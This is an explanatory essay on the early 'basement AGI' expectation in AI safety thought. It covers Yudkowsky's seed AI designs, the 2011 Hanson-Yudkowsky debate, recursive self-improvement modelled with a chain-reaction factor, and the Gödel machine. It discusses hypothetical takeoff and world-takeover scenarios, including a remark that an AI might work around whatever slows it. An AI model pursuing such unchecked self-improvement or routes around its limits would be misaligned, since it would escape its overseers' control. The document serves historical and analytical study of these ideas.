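# The "basement AGI" expectation in early AI safety thought, and how it gave way to a view of gradual, public AI

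## What was the "basement AGI" expectation?

The "basement AGI" expectation was the view that a few people with ordinary computers might build superhuman artificial intelligence in private. A small circle of writers and programmers, who met largely on internet mailing lists, came to hold it around 2000. They imagined a program that would start out less able than a person, rewrite its own code to become more intelligent, and soon far surpass its makers. By the 2020s, most people who worked on AI safety instead expected large companies to build stronger and stronger systems step by step, with products the public could use along the way.

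Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a hard takeoff, or "foom", is one that lasts hours to months, usually within a single project. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI, measured in arithmetic operations. Early writers mostly called it "hardware".

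The idea has older roots. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with this passage. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and in a 1993 essay he expected the means to create it to exist within thirty years.

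### The mailing lists and the Institute

In the 1990s the main place to argue about such things was the Extropians list, an email list run by the Extropy Institute for people with high hopes for future technology. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists notable members including the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI theorist who became the chief author of the basement expectation. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people, including Good and Minsky, to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks.

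In April 1999, Yudkowsky, then nineteen, set up a restricted mailing list for "Singularitarians" as an offshoot of an existing list. He passed on complaints that the parent list had too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *LIST: Singularitarians* that the new list had a surplus of brains relative to money, so he would relax the entry standards for millionaires. A theory in which brains mattered and money mostly did not would suit such a group well, though that is no argument against the theory.

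Another list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), began in February 2000. Yudkowsky's *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) describes it as a moderated forum that favored advanced topics over rehashing the basics. In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant that the AI would remain benevolent as it changed itself. When the Institute received tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky's announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described its long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly.

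Most academic AI researchers at the time built programs for particular tasks, such as playing chess or recognising speech, and few were trying to build a general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the field had made little progress because its founders had planned small projects for feeble computers, and so had adopted theories of the mind that promised success on that scale. He was an outsider to the profession, but his view helps explain why a handful of amateurs on the lists could imagine themselves in the lead if they believed the professionals were not really trying.

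### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky's first full strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), called for something close to the opposite of a basement project. He already wanted a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself, and then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again. But he thought a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He therefore planned to make the core design open source, so that anyone could read and improve the code. An industry would grow around it, as one had around the World Wide Web, and the finished program would run on rented supercomputers. He set 2010 as the target date, and preferred 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise come first.

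Most of this plan was obsolete within months. In May 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that he had published a guide to building a seed AI, and added, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." After the Institute opened in July, he put a note at the top of the old plan saying that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not intend to work in the open, and that "a private research team" would design the seed AI. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now thought.

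He attributed the switch to a better understanding of seed AI, which might allow a team to build one with fewer resources. He did not cite a program that had done anything new. The Institute thus adopted two central parts of the basement expectation, few people and privacy, based on a theory.

### "A brain in a box in a basement"

The expectation takes its name from a phrase Yudkowsky used in a debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street on 29 June 2011, transcribed in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky used it for the scenario that he and his colleagues tended to picture. He told the audience that he loved the phrase and had stolen it from another person, whom he did not name.

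In the scenario Yudkowsky then described, an AI programming team, much like the small groups already trying to build AGI, arrives at some new and deep insights. The team combines them with what other scientists have published, works in its basement for a while, and comes out with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The intelligence explosion follows. Later in the evening he said that the thing to watch for was the first prototype that really worked. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he imagines it on "a two gigahertz processor", an ordinary computer at the time. When an audience member asked whether the team would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world, he answered, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." The audience laughed, but a moment earlier he had said that the Institute planned to keep its most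 important insights private while hoping that everyone else would publish theirs.

The sources mostly describe a small team, though retellings sometimes reduce it to a lone genius. As early as 1998, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky wrote of "a few Specialists writing the Last Lines of Code". *The Plan to Singularity* described the Institute starting with one or two full-time developers and growing, once it found a major sponsor, to a couple of dozen people, some of them in public relations. Yudkowsky thought an organisation of that size could probably reach its goal, given unlimited time. The solitary inventor appears most vividly in Hanson's side of the 2011 debate. He compared the scenario to a James Bond villain on an island and to Captain Nemo, who invents the submarine and much else in the film, though Hanson said that even Nemo had a couple of people with him.

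The team was expected to read everyone else's papers while keeping its own work secret.

### Five claims

The "basement AGI" expectation combines five claims. People tended to accept or reject them together, but each can be true or false without the others.

| Claim | What it holds | How it could fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Few people | A team of a few people, or at most a few dozen, is enough | Only an organisation of thousands can find the method, although the finished program runs on one machine |
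| Little hardware | Ordinary computers are enough | A small team succeeds, but only with a supercomputer |
| In private | Outsiders see little or nothing before the AI is already very powerful | A small team publishes its steps or sells early versions, and the last version still takes off |
| Suddenly | Takeoff lasts hours to months | An AI rewrites itself, but each round brings only a small gain and the process takes decades |
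| By rewriting itself | The AI's changes to its own code drive the takeoff | Human programmers find one missing idea, and that idea alone produces the jump |

The fifth claim is a case of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI's gains in ability help it or its successors make further gains. Recursive self-improvement also includes cases that aren't a "brain in a box", such as an AI that helps a thousand engineers design the next AI.

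Several of the people involved held only some of these claims. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan called for an AI that would rewrite itself, but not for secrecy or cheap hardware. Vinge, replying to his commentators in 1998, ranked a very hard takeoff among finely distributed systems as the most likely outcome, though he warned that it was foolish to bet on such things. Such a takeoff would be sudden, but it would not start in a basement. More recently, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who still defends much of the old picture, has kept the small team, the modest hardware and the suddenness, but he writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that he does not think a foom requires recursive self-improvement.

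Yudkowsky later made a similar point about his own position in a 2013 paper that described two extreme cases. In the local case, one leading project that shares little with its rivals makes a breakthrough and pulls away from all the others. In the global case, many AI projects trade improvements with each other, and none gets far ahead. Yudkowsky wrote that the two extremes differ along many dimensions that "could potentially fail to be correlated".

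He still kept the five claims together, and he explained why. If an AI gains enough from improving itself, the first project to reach that point wins whatever the other conditions are, because no rival has time to catch up. The claims are logically separate, but much of his reasoning for the others, including the idea that a few people could outpace the rest of the world, depended on his confidence in very large gains from self-improvement. If that confidence was misplaced, each of the other claims would need its own support.

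### Who believed it

Nobody seems to have counted the people who held this expectation, and most of the evidence comes from them. In May 2001 Yudkowsky, in *Re: making microsingularities*, told the Extropians list that "a significant faction", to which he belonged, regarded the idea of a slow Singularity as silly. He gave no number, but "faction" implies that others on the list disagreed. A year later a poster who signed himself spike66 recalled a group at an Extropian conference comparing soft and hard takeoffs. His message survives in the reply by Yudkowsky (2002), *Re: singularity logic loop*. In the hardest version he knew of, which he thought "Eliezer et al" favoured, the AI writes all the necessary software itself in the last few minutes. Even among enthusiasts, then, people could associate the extreme form of the view with one group.

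A few others besides that group wanted to build a seed AI. Ben Goertzel, who was developing a system named Novamente, discussed on SL4 how such a program might absorb patterns of thought from people, as in Goertzel (2002), *RE: Seed AI*. An old version of LessWrong's wiki page *seed ai* lists the Singularity Institute, OpenCog and Adaptive AI as organisations pursuing one. The first two were not fully independent, since OpenCog began in 2008 with a grant from the Institute and code from Novamente, and Goertzel was the Institute's director of research at the time. Pursuing a seed AI commits a group to only one, or perhaps two, of the five claims.

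By 2011 Yudkowsky, speaking for the Institute, could say "we tend to visualize" this scenario. Hanson thought it unlikely, but still likely enough that somebody should be working on it. Byrnes, writing in 2025, remembers that "a decade or two ago" it was "pretty common" to discuss scenarios of this kind, which he associates especially with Yudkowsky. That puts the discussions in roughly 2005 to 2015, when the community around the Institute had grown well beyond the mailing lists. But Byrnes is recalling what people discussed, and many of them, most notably Hanson, did not believe in the basement scenario.

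## How was a seed AI supposed to work?

Programmers would first write a weak but complete mind and give it access to its own source code. The AI would then improve parts of that code, and each improvement would help it find the next. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" and wrote the main early accounts of the design, which nobody had yet built.

In November 1999 Yudkowsky defined a seed AI on the Extropians mailing list as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its overall design. It would keep redesigning itself until it had either got all it could out of the available hardware or become intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. An AI with nanotechnology could build itself better computers, so its original hardware would no longer limit it.

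The term is at least a year older than that message. In September 1998 Yudkowsky announced a half-finished document called "Coding a Transhuman AI", with "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. It grew out of an argument with the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky tried to list every principle that would affect the AI's course, and realized the list needed its own page. A new version followed in May 2000, then "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001 and a long academic chapter in 2002.

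Yudkowsky expected most of the work on a seed AI to go into giving it general intelligence. In February 2002 a correspondent suggested that programmers could add self-improvement and Friendliness to a general AI as separate applications. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI was all three together. He guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it Friendly. The team would therefore still have to solve a problem that AI researchers had failed to solve for fifty years. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Yudkowsky wrote that without substantial intelligence to begin with, the program would never get beyond the level of an optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster without understanding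 what they are for.

### One round of the loop

Yudkowsky thought people were bad at programming because evolution had given them eyes but no sense for code. He compared a programmer to a blind painter who paints a picture one pixel at a time. A seed AI would have that sense, which he called a "codic cortex" after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight.

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) used a program that plays tic-tac-toe to explain how an AI could have a sense for code. A person reads the code line by line and reasons about what the whole must do. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track and falls back on a memory of what the code was meant to do. An AI with a codic cortex would take in the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice small features first, such as a missing safety check, as an eye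 picks out an edge, and then larger ones, such as how neatly the program divides into parts. One way to build this sense would be to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and form a picture of the line from the results. Other parts of the mind would have to decide what to change, because the codic cortex would only perceive code.

In one round, the AI might try to improve the routine that fetches concepts from memory. Yudkowsky mentioned two measures that would suit this routine: how quickly a concept comes up and how useful it turns out to be. The AI inspects the routine and traces a poor score to a particular method in the code. It has to know what that method is for so that it can write a replacement that serves the same purpose. It then tests the new version against the old one and keeps whichever scores better.

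So far the AI has only acquired a faster memory. Its self-improvement becomes recursive if the faster memory also makes it a better programmer, for instance because it recalls a useful trick while redesigning the next part. It can also return to the memory routine later, with more skill, and improve it again. Yudkowsky called the point at which the AI becomes partly the cause of its own abilities "self-encapsulation". He warned that a second improvement does not guarantee a third. As long as the AI had reworked only a few small components, it would contribute little compared with the human programmers.

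A young seed AI would also have to start with small jobs, because a weak mind can understand only small pieces of a complicated system such as its own code. The programmers would therefore pick simple parts for it to work on and supply clear measures of success. Yudkowsky thought even a dim AI could do useful work here, since a computer does not get bored and can carry out long chains of simple steps very fast. Optimizing compilers already beat most human programmers at low-level tuning by doing more work on each line.

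### From tic-tac-toe to takeoff

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written for the SL4 mailing list that August, listed the much less dramatic steps before the loop. The parts of the mind would first have to work in isolation. Then they would have to produce one "choreographed" thought together, meaning that the programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the general machinery until it came out. Next, the programmers would write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, delete the concept "three", and see whether the program could form "three" again. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe around the middle of this list.

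Yudkowsky divided the project into three overlapping stages. In the first, the team works toward general intelligence, and the program modifies itself only in unintelligent ways. In the second, the AI comes to understand its own design and rewrites itself from a human programming language into machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly. In the third, its skills, especially at design, rise to human level, or it gets more hardware, until it takes off. In this stage the staff would do more teaching than programming. He expected it to go faster than the first two.

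Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as beginning once the AI was on a curve of self-improvement that needed no significant human input and would not stop until the AI was well beyond human intelligence. Unlike the usual definition, this one sets no time limit. Takeoff also need not start when the program first edits its own code. Yudkowsky thought it would most likely start after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it was a human's equal. For safety, though, he wanted the team to assume that takeoff could start in the second stage or even the first. He believed he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which were necessary. The structure of Friendliness therefore had to be complete before the AI moved into machine code or became notably creative about its own design.

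The 2002 chapter lists phases in which the work would shift from people to the AI. At first the team does no better with the AI than with an ordinary compiler. Then the AI improves a handful of components, and a major change by the programmers occasionally leads to a secondary improvement. Later the AI does much of the work, but the ideas that drive progress still come from people. In the last phase listed, the AI and the programmers make the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. Yudkowsky admitted that the list was visibly incomplete. He considered the obvious next phases, in which the AI matches and then surpasses the programmers, taboo among AI researchers.

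### Eurisko

Yudkowsky could point to one existing program, Eurisko, by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. Some of its heuristics operated on other heuristics, so the program could improve the rules it used to look for improvements. *The Plan to Singularity* gives an example of the kind of refinement Yudkowsky hoped for in his own system: the rule "investigate extreme cases" becomes "investigate cases close to extremes".

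In that plan Yudkowsky described Eurisko as the "best existing example of a seed AI", and of any AI. He considered a program's performance promising if it had done at least one thing that no human had done, and he thought Eurisko had met this test in fields from game-playing to chip design. Eurisko combined general heuristics with a separate model of each field. In June 1999 Yudkowsky also grouped it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as "scalable software", which gets qualitatively better, not just faster, with more computing power.

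Yet Eurisko never took off. Yudkowsky (1998) argued in *Singularity Analysis* that this was because it could refine its rules within domains it already had a model of, but could not write the code for new domains or rework its own overall design. Such a program can "only optimize optimizers", he wrote, and eventually runs out of improvements it can make. An AI that understood its own architecture could invent new abilities. Yudkowsky suspected that architecture was the last bottleneck before superintelligence, though he called this a guess and did not hold it strongly.

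Eurisko can be used as evidence for or against seed AI. It improved some of its own rules and got useful results, but then it stopped improving, and a skeptic could reasonably expect the next such program to get a little further and stop too. The evidence was thin in any case. Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Since Lenat had not released the source code, outsiders could not rerun the program to see where or why it stopped.

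### The Gödel machine

A program that tests changes to its own code may keep a bad change if its tests miss the flaw. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber specified a self-rewriting program that changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. An old LessWrong wiki page describes the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of a seed AI.

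The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, formal statements taken as given. These describe its hardware, its complete initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. The proof searcher works through possible proofs and looks for a theorem of one particular form:

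expected utility if the machine switches to new code *p* now > expected utility if it keeps running its present code

The present code includes the proof searcher, so the right-hand side already counts the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Once the machine has a proof, it switches to the new code, which may replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher.

The definition is clean, but the proof requirement makes the machine impractical. A blind search through proofs grows exponentially with their length, so with ten possible moves at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs of fifty steps. Better theorem provers would shorten the search, but they would not supply the axioms. To prove what a new piece of code will achieve in, say, a conversation or a stock market, the machine would need a complete formal description of that setting, which nobody has.

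Many useful changes are also hard to prove useful in this way. A new memory routine might be faster on nearly all inputs and slower on a few. A programmer would measure it on typical inputs and keep it, but the Gödel machine would have to prove something about the inputs it will receive. Some good rewrites can't be proved good from a given set of axioms, so the machine would never make them. The self-rewriting systems that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 rely on tests instead of proofs.

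### When the loop runs away and when it fades

Even a proven improvement might not lead to another. In 2002 Yudkowsky compared the problem to a row of dominoes. Their arrangement matters more than the fall of any one, since a single domino may knock down two others or the entire row.

Yudkowsky had first tried to describe this process in *Singularity Analysis*, using three quantities. Power is the hardware available to the AI, which stays roughly fixed in the short run. Efficiency is how much intelligence the code produces from a given amount of power. Intelligence lets the AI rewrite its code to be more efficient. If a gain in intelligence produces almost no extra efficiency, the AI has hit a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the AI has passed what Yudkowsky called the "Transcend Point". He expected a bottleneck somewhere below human level, then a sharp jump to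 well beyond it. But he granted that Max More could be right, and that an AI might stick at human level if the three quantities happened to have the right values, though he thought this could last ten years at most.

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* put the question in terms of a number from nuclear physics, k. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. On December 2, 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team brought a pile of uranium and graphite bricks to a k of 1.0006. Although k was barely above 1, the neutron level doubled every two minutes and rose about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before they shut the pile down.

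For a seed AI, k is the number of further units of improvement that one unit makes possible. Suppose that the programmers make a first improvement of one unit, and that each later round is k times the size of the one before. The total after n rounds is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

when k is not equal to 1, and simply n when it is. If k is below 1, the total can never exceed 1 / (1 − k).

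| Further units from each unit (k) | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | Levels off at 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | Grows by one unit a round |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | 137,796 | Grows exponentially |

After ten rounds, the total in the best case is only about two and a half times the total in the worst. Someone watching, with no exact way to measure a "unit", could easily fail to see which case they were in. A loop that fades can still produce large gains. With a k of 0.99 the total levels off at 100 units, and with 0.999 at 1,000. Depending on what a unit is worth, that might be enough for an AI to surpass its makers without any runaway.

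The formula counts rounds but leaves out how long each one takes. A hundred rounds take a little over three months if each lasts a day, and a century if each lasts a year. If the first round takes a day and every later round takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 days, or nearly three years. With a k of 1.1, those ten rounds produce a total of about 16 units.

Fermi's pile depended on a delay of this kind. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's prompt gains would come from rewriting its software or from buying or stealing time on existing computers. Its delayed gains would include anything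 that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's "intelligence explosion" was the case in which prompt gains alone put k well above 1.

Hardware can stop the self-improvement loop or restart it. In the 1999 definition, the AI already halted when it could get no more out of its hardware. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that a project with an impressive result might then attract the money for hundreds of times as much computing power, an increase unlike anything in the evolution of the human brain. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and analyzes how limits on computation restrict them.

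The most serious omission is probably that improvements get harder to find, because programmers and programs alike tend to find the easy ones first. Suppose k starts at 1.1 and drops by 0.01 each round. The improvements grow to about 1.7 units around the eleventh round, then shrink. Yudkowsky described a harsher version, the "intelligence fizzle", in which w units of work return only the natural logarithm of w. An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 6.908. If it adds that gain to its original effort and tries again, it gets 6.915, and the next attempt also gives 6.915. Under this assumption, a million AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one such AI.

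His main argument against the fizzle came from human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution also worked by blind selection over millions of years, so it offers at best indirect evidence about a program that edits code.

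Yudkowsky had another reason to think k might rise. In February 2002 he wrote to SL4 that human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially while the brains that produce it stayed the same. In a seed AI, the thing doing the improving would improve too. He concluded only that one could not assume the AI's progress would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later.

Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as an argument from analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. An AI might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, whereas the pile could not push out its own control rods. More importantly, Fermi could calculate k, and he knew beforehand that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody could do a similar calculation for an AI, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that researchers had no strong grasp of how hard it would be to improve one.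 The mathematics shows how much depends on k, but it is no reason to think that k is above 1 for an AI.

### The dates

Yudkowsky's early dates came from considerations other than a program that rewrites itself. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, his 1996 essay "Staring Into the Singularity" contained a calculation that pointed to 2021. It extrapolated the growth of computer hardware and added a simple model in which hardware helps to improve hardware.

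*The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010 because Yudkowsky saw AI as in a race with nanotechnology, which he gave even odds of arriving by about that year. If AI research continued at its current rate, he expected it to succeed around 2020. The plan allowed about four years to build a substantial base of users for the early AI software and six more for everything else. He called all the development times "wild guesses" and conceded that the date on his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was slightly unrealistic.

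By 2001 he was making predictions about his own team's program. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, quotes his guess that the Institute's final stage of seed AI would go "critical" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The archive lists this as a prediction for 2010, which is stricter than his range, but 2020 also passed without such an event.

Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter gives no date for success. He wrote that "we have no idea" at what point an AI's self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast it would progress after that.

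## Why did people think a few programmers could do it?

In 1999 Yudkowsky himself thought a few programmers could not do it alone. He argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that such a team would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and the tools needed to write them. He listed fourteen stages, from a new programming language called Flare to superintelligence, and he wanted outsiders to do much of the work. Volunteers would test the core software, and companies would build on it because it made ordinary programming cheaper. He reasoned that every brilliant idea would attract more programmers to an open project but make more work for the same few people in a closed one.

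He gave this up in 2000 and cut the fourteen stages to three, because what he saw as a better understanding of seed AI had led him to believe that a private team could do the work.

The reversal in 2000 was less complete than it looks. Yudkowsky dropped the industry that was supposed to lead up to Elisson, the project that would write the seed AI, but he kept something like Elisson. In the old plan, everything before the last two stages served to build up code, skills and money for that project. He already thought it might have to be centralized and would need exceptional talent. He also meant to run the finished program quietly, perhaps on whatever hardware was lying around in the Institute's basement, or on machines rented for a few days for a couple of million dollars.

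In the same plan, Yudkowsky had traced the failures of earlier AI researchers to theories that suited their small projects. The new Institute was also a small project, which is a reason to examine the arguments for its theory closely, though it doesn't make the theory wrong. Hanson and Yudkowsky went through those arguments at their 2011 debate.

### The genome

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to store, so the whole genome fits into 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky told the audience that at least 90% of this was almost certainly junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the entire body, and only part of that can be for the brain. He concluded that the brain was not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, although it used its complexity far better. If the brain's design fit into so little space, perhaps a few people could write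 it.

Readers of the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* argued about the figure. One objected that much of the DNA outside the genes has a purpose, such as switching genes on and off. Another answered that these stretches probably take up less room than the genes do. A comparison with the mouse suggested that natural selection was preserving at least 5% of the human genome, which is still within Yudkowsky's 10%. A further objection was that DNA needs a living cell to do anything, and the cell's machinery contains information too.

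A better objection in the same discussion was that length is a poor measure of difficulty. One commenter thought a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be far harder to understand than a billion megabytes of parts descriptions with ten insights among them. The limit that the genome puts on the design's length therefore doesn't limit the time people might need to find it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky cited an estimate that natural selection went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. A team that tested a billion designs a second for a century would test about 3 × 10¹⁸. To match even the lower estimate, each test would have to yield as much progress as about 300 billion organisms did in evolution. Evolution may usually need even more organisms to produce intelligence, because observers exist only on planets where it succeeded.

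Yudkowsky replied that evolution is a terrible way to design things. A mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes 875 generations to get through a population of half a million. Evolution has also produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because half a wheel is rarely any use and evolution can't work toward a finished design the way a person can.

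He was surely right that foresight saves many trials, but nobody knew whether it saved enough to make designing a mind feasible. Programmers had already imitated evolution with genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate designs. These algorithms could design radio antennas, but Yudkowsky thought that, on the computers of the time, they were far from able to design a spider's brain.

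The genome also leaves out almost everything an adult knows. A newborn has the full design but can't do any job. Hanson distinguished architecture from content, and compared minds to cities. He predicted that few people would move to a better-planned New York built in the desert, because a city is useful mostly for the many people in it and the many specific things they do. He thought a mind's strength similarly lay in its content, a large stock of facts, routines and strategies.

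Yudkowsky answered that an AI could download much of its content from the internet, and that there might be one master trick for learning the rest, just as the experimental method did not have to be invented separately for chemistry and biology. This is a good answer to the worry about staff, since a small team does not have to type in what its program can read, but it is much less relevant to hardware. A few programmers could write a short program that needed a vast amount of calculation to learn anything, but they could not run it on an ordinary computer.

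### Ten insights

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights, each as big as an insight into causality from *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He made this guess after using *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* to consider what researchers did and did not yet seem to understand. He was sure the number was not one or a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred.

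The basement expectation depends a good deal on how many ideas are missing. If it's ten, one team might find several of them and read about the others in journals. Later in the debate Yudkowsky imagined roughly this, with his side having five insights and other people publishing the rest. If it's thousands, many groups will each find some, and it's hard to see how one team could get far ahead.

He admitted that the estimate was intuitive. An encyclopedia can show only the gaps that specialists have noticed, so there is no way to count the ideas that no one has yet thought to look for. Yudkowsky's own view had also changed a lot since 1999, when he wrote that a seed AI would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding" and criticized earlier researchers for hoping to manage with a few simple principles.

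Hanson, who had worked in AI for nine years, said that older researchers tended to see new architectures as old ones with new names. He thought the main thing programs lacked was knowledge. Lenat had drawn the same lesson from Eurisko, his self-improving program, and had gone on to build Cyc, a huge collection of facts in a form a computer could reason with. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had not succeeded either, and counted this against the theory. Hanson replied that Cyc might need still more knowledge, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong kind. The two cases gave little support to either man's view, since Eurisko fell short with an elegant design and little knowledge, and Cyc fell short despite having a great deal of knowledge.

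An audience member pointed out that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database, which is a difficulty even if the guess of ten was right. An employee can carry an idea out in their head. If only a few insights were needed, it would therefore be easier for one team to take the lead, but also easier to lose it. Hanson agreed that if only one thing matters, one team is likely at some point to have it while the others don't. Yudkowsky thought a team could keep its secrets if it spent enough on them, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example.

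### Chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their ancestors separated some five million years ago. He argued that this was too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. He saw human intelligence as a small, late addition to what evolution had already built. A slight change in design had apparently produced an immense gain in intelligence, so a programmer who found the right change might achieve a similar gain.

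Hanson instead attributed the gap to language, which let humans build on what others had learned. Culture of this kind brings little benefit until there is enough of it, so a species that passes the threshold can pull far ahead without a much better brain.

Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, a bonobo (he called him a chimpanzee) who as an infant picked up human skills by watching researchers try to teach them to his mother. Kanzi grew up among people and their culture but did not become a scientist. Hanson answered that most animals can't be domesticated, so their absence from human workplaces is little evidence of how clever they are. That may explain why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs like sweeping floors, but it is a weak explanation for why Kanzi, who was willing to learn, never did any science.

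Still, the objection about culture has force, and Yudkowsky discussed it in 2013. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but there are also far more humans, and they can talk and write. The part of the achievement due to population and writing can't also be credited to better individual brains, so the gap between the species overstates what a change in brain design can do by itself.

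A second worry is that the step from ape to human was very difficult and our ancestors were lucky. Yudkowsky answered it with an example about locks. Suppose many people each have five hours to pick five locks, one of which takes ten hours on average and another a hundred. Nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour lock takes no longer than the ten-hour one, because anyone it delayed for long ran out of time. By the same reasoning, on a planet where intelligent life evolved, the hardest evolutionary steps should be spaced roughly evenly over the planet's history. The time from early hominids to modern humans is far too short for such a step, and even the fifty million years from mouse-like ancestors is probably too short, so any hard step most likely came earlier.

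This is a fairly strong reason to think that the last stretch is short. But evolution began that stretch with a working ape brain, and no AI team had anything like one. Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Even if he is right, the first eighty years of work could still take thousands of people. The comparison with chimpanzees is much better evidence for a sudden jump near the human level than for the idea that a small team could build AGI.

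### Two billion cycles a second

Yudkowsky once picked up a laptop and said that it ran at about two billion cycles a second, while his head ran at about two hundred. A program that could think as a person does, but a million times faster, would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds and the 2,400 years since Socrates in about 21 hours (Yudkowsky said eight), so a team that had one would hardly need to hire anyone.

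The comparison leaves out that a brain's neurons all work at once. In 2013 Yudkowsky used a crude estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second for one brain. A processor that did two billion operations a second would need five million seconds, or about 58 days, to do what the brain does in one second. Someone in the audience asked about a case like this, in which the first artificial brain ran at a billionth of human speed and other teams had time to catch up.

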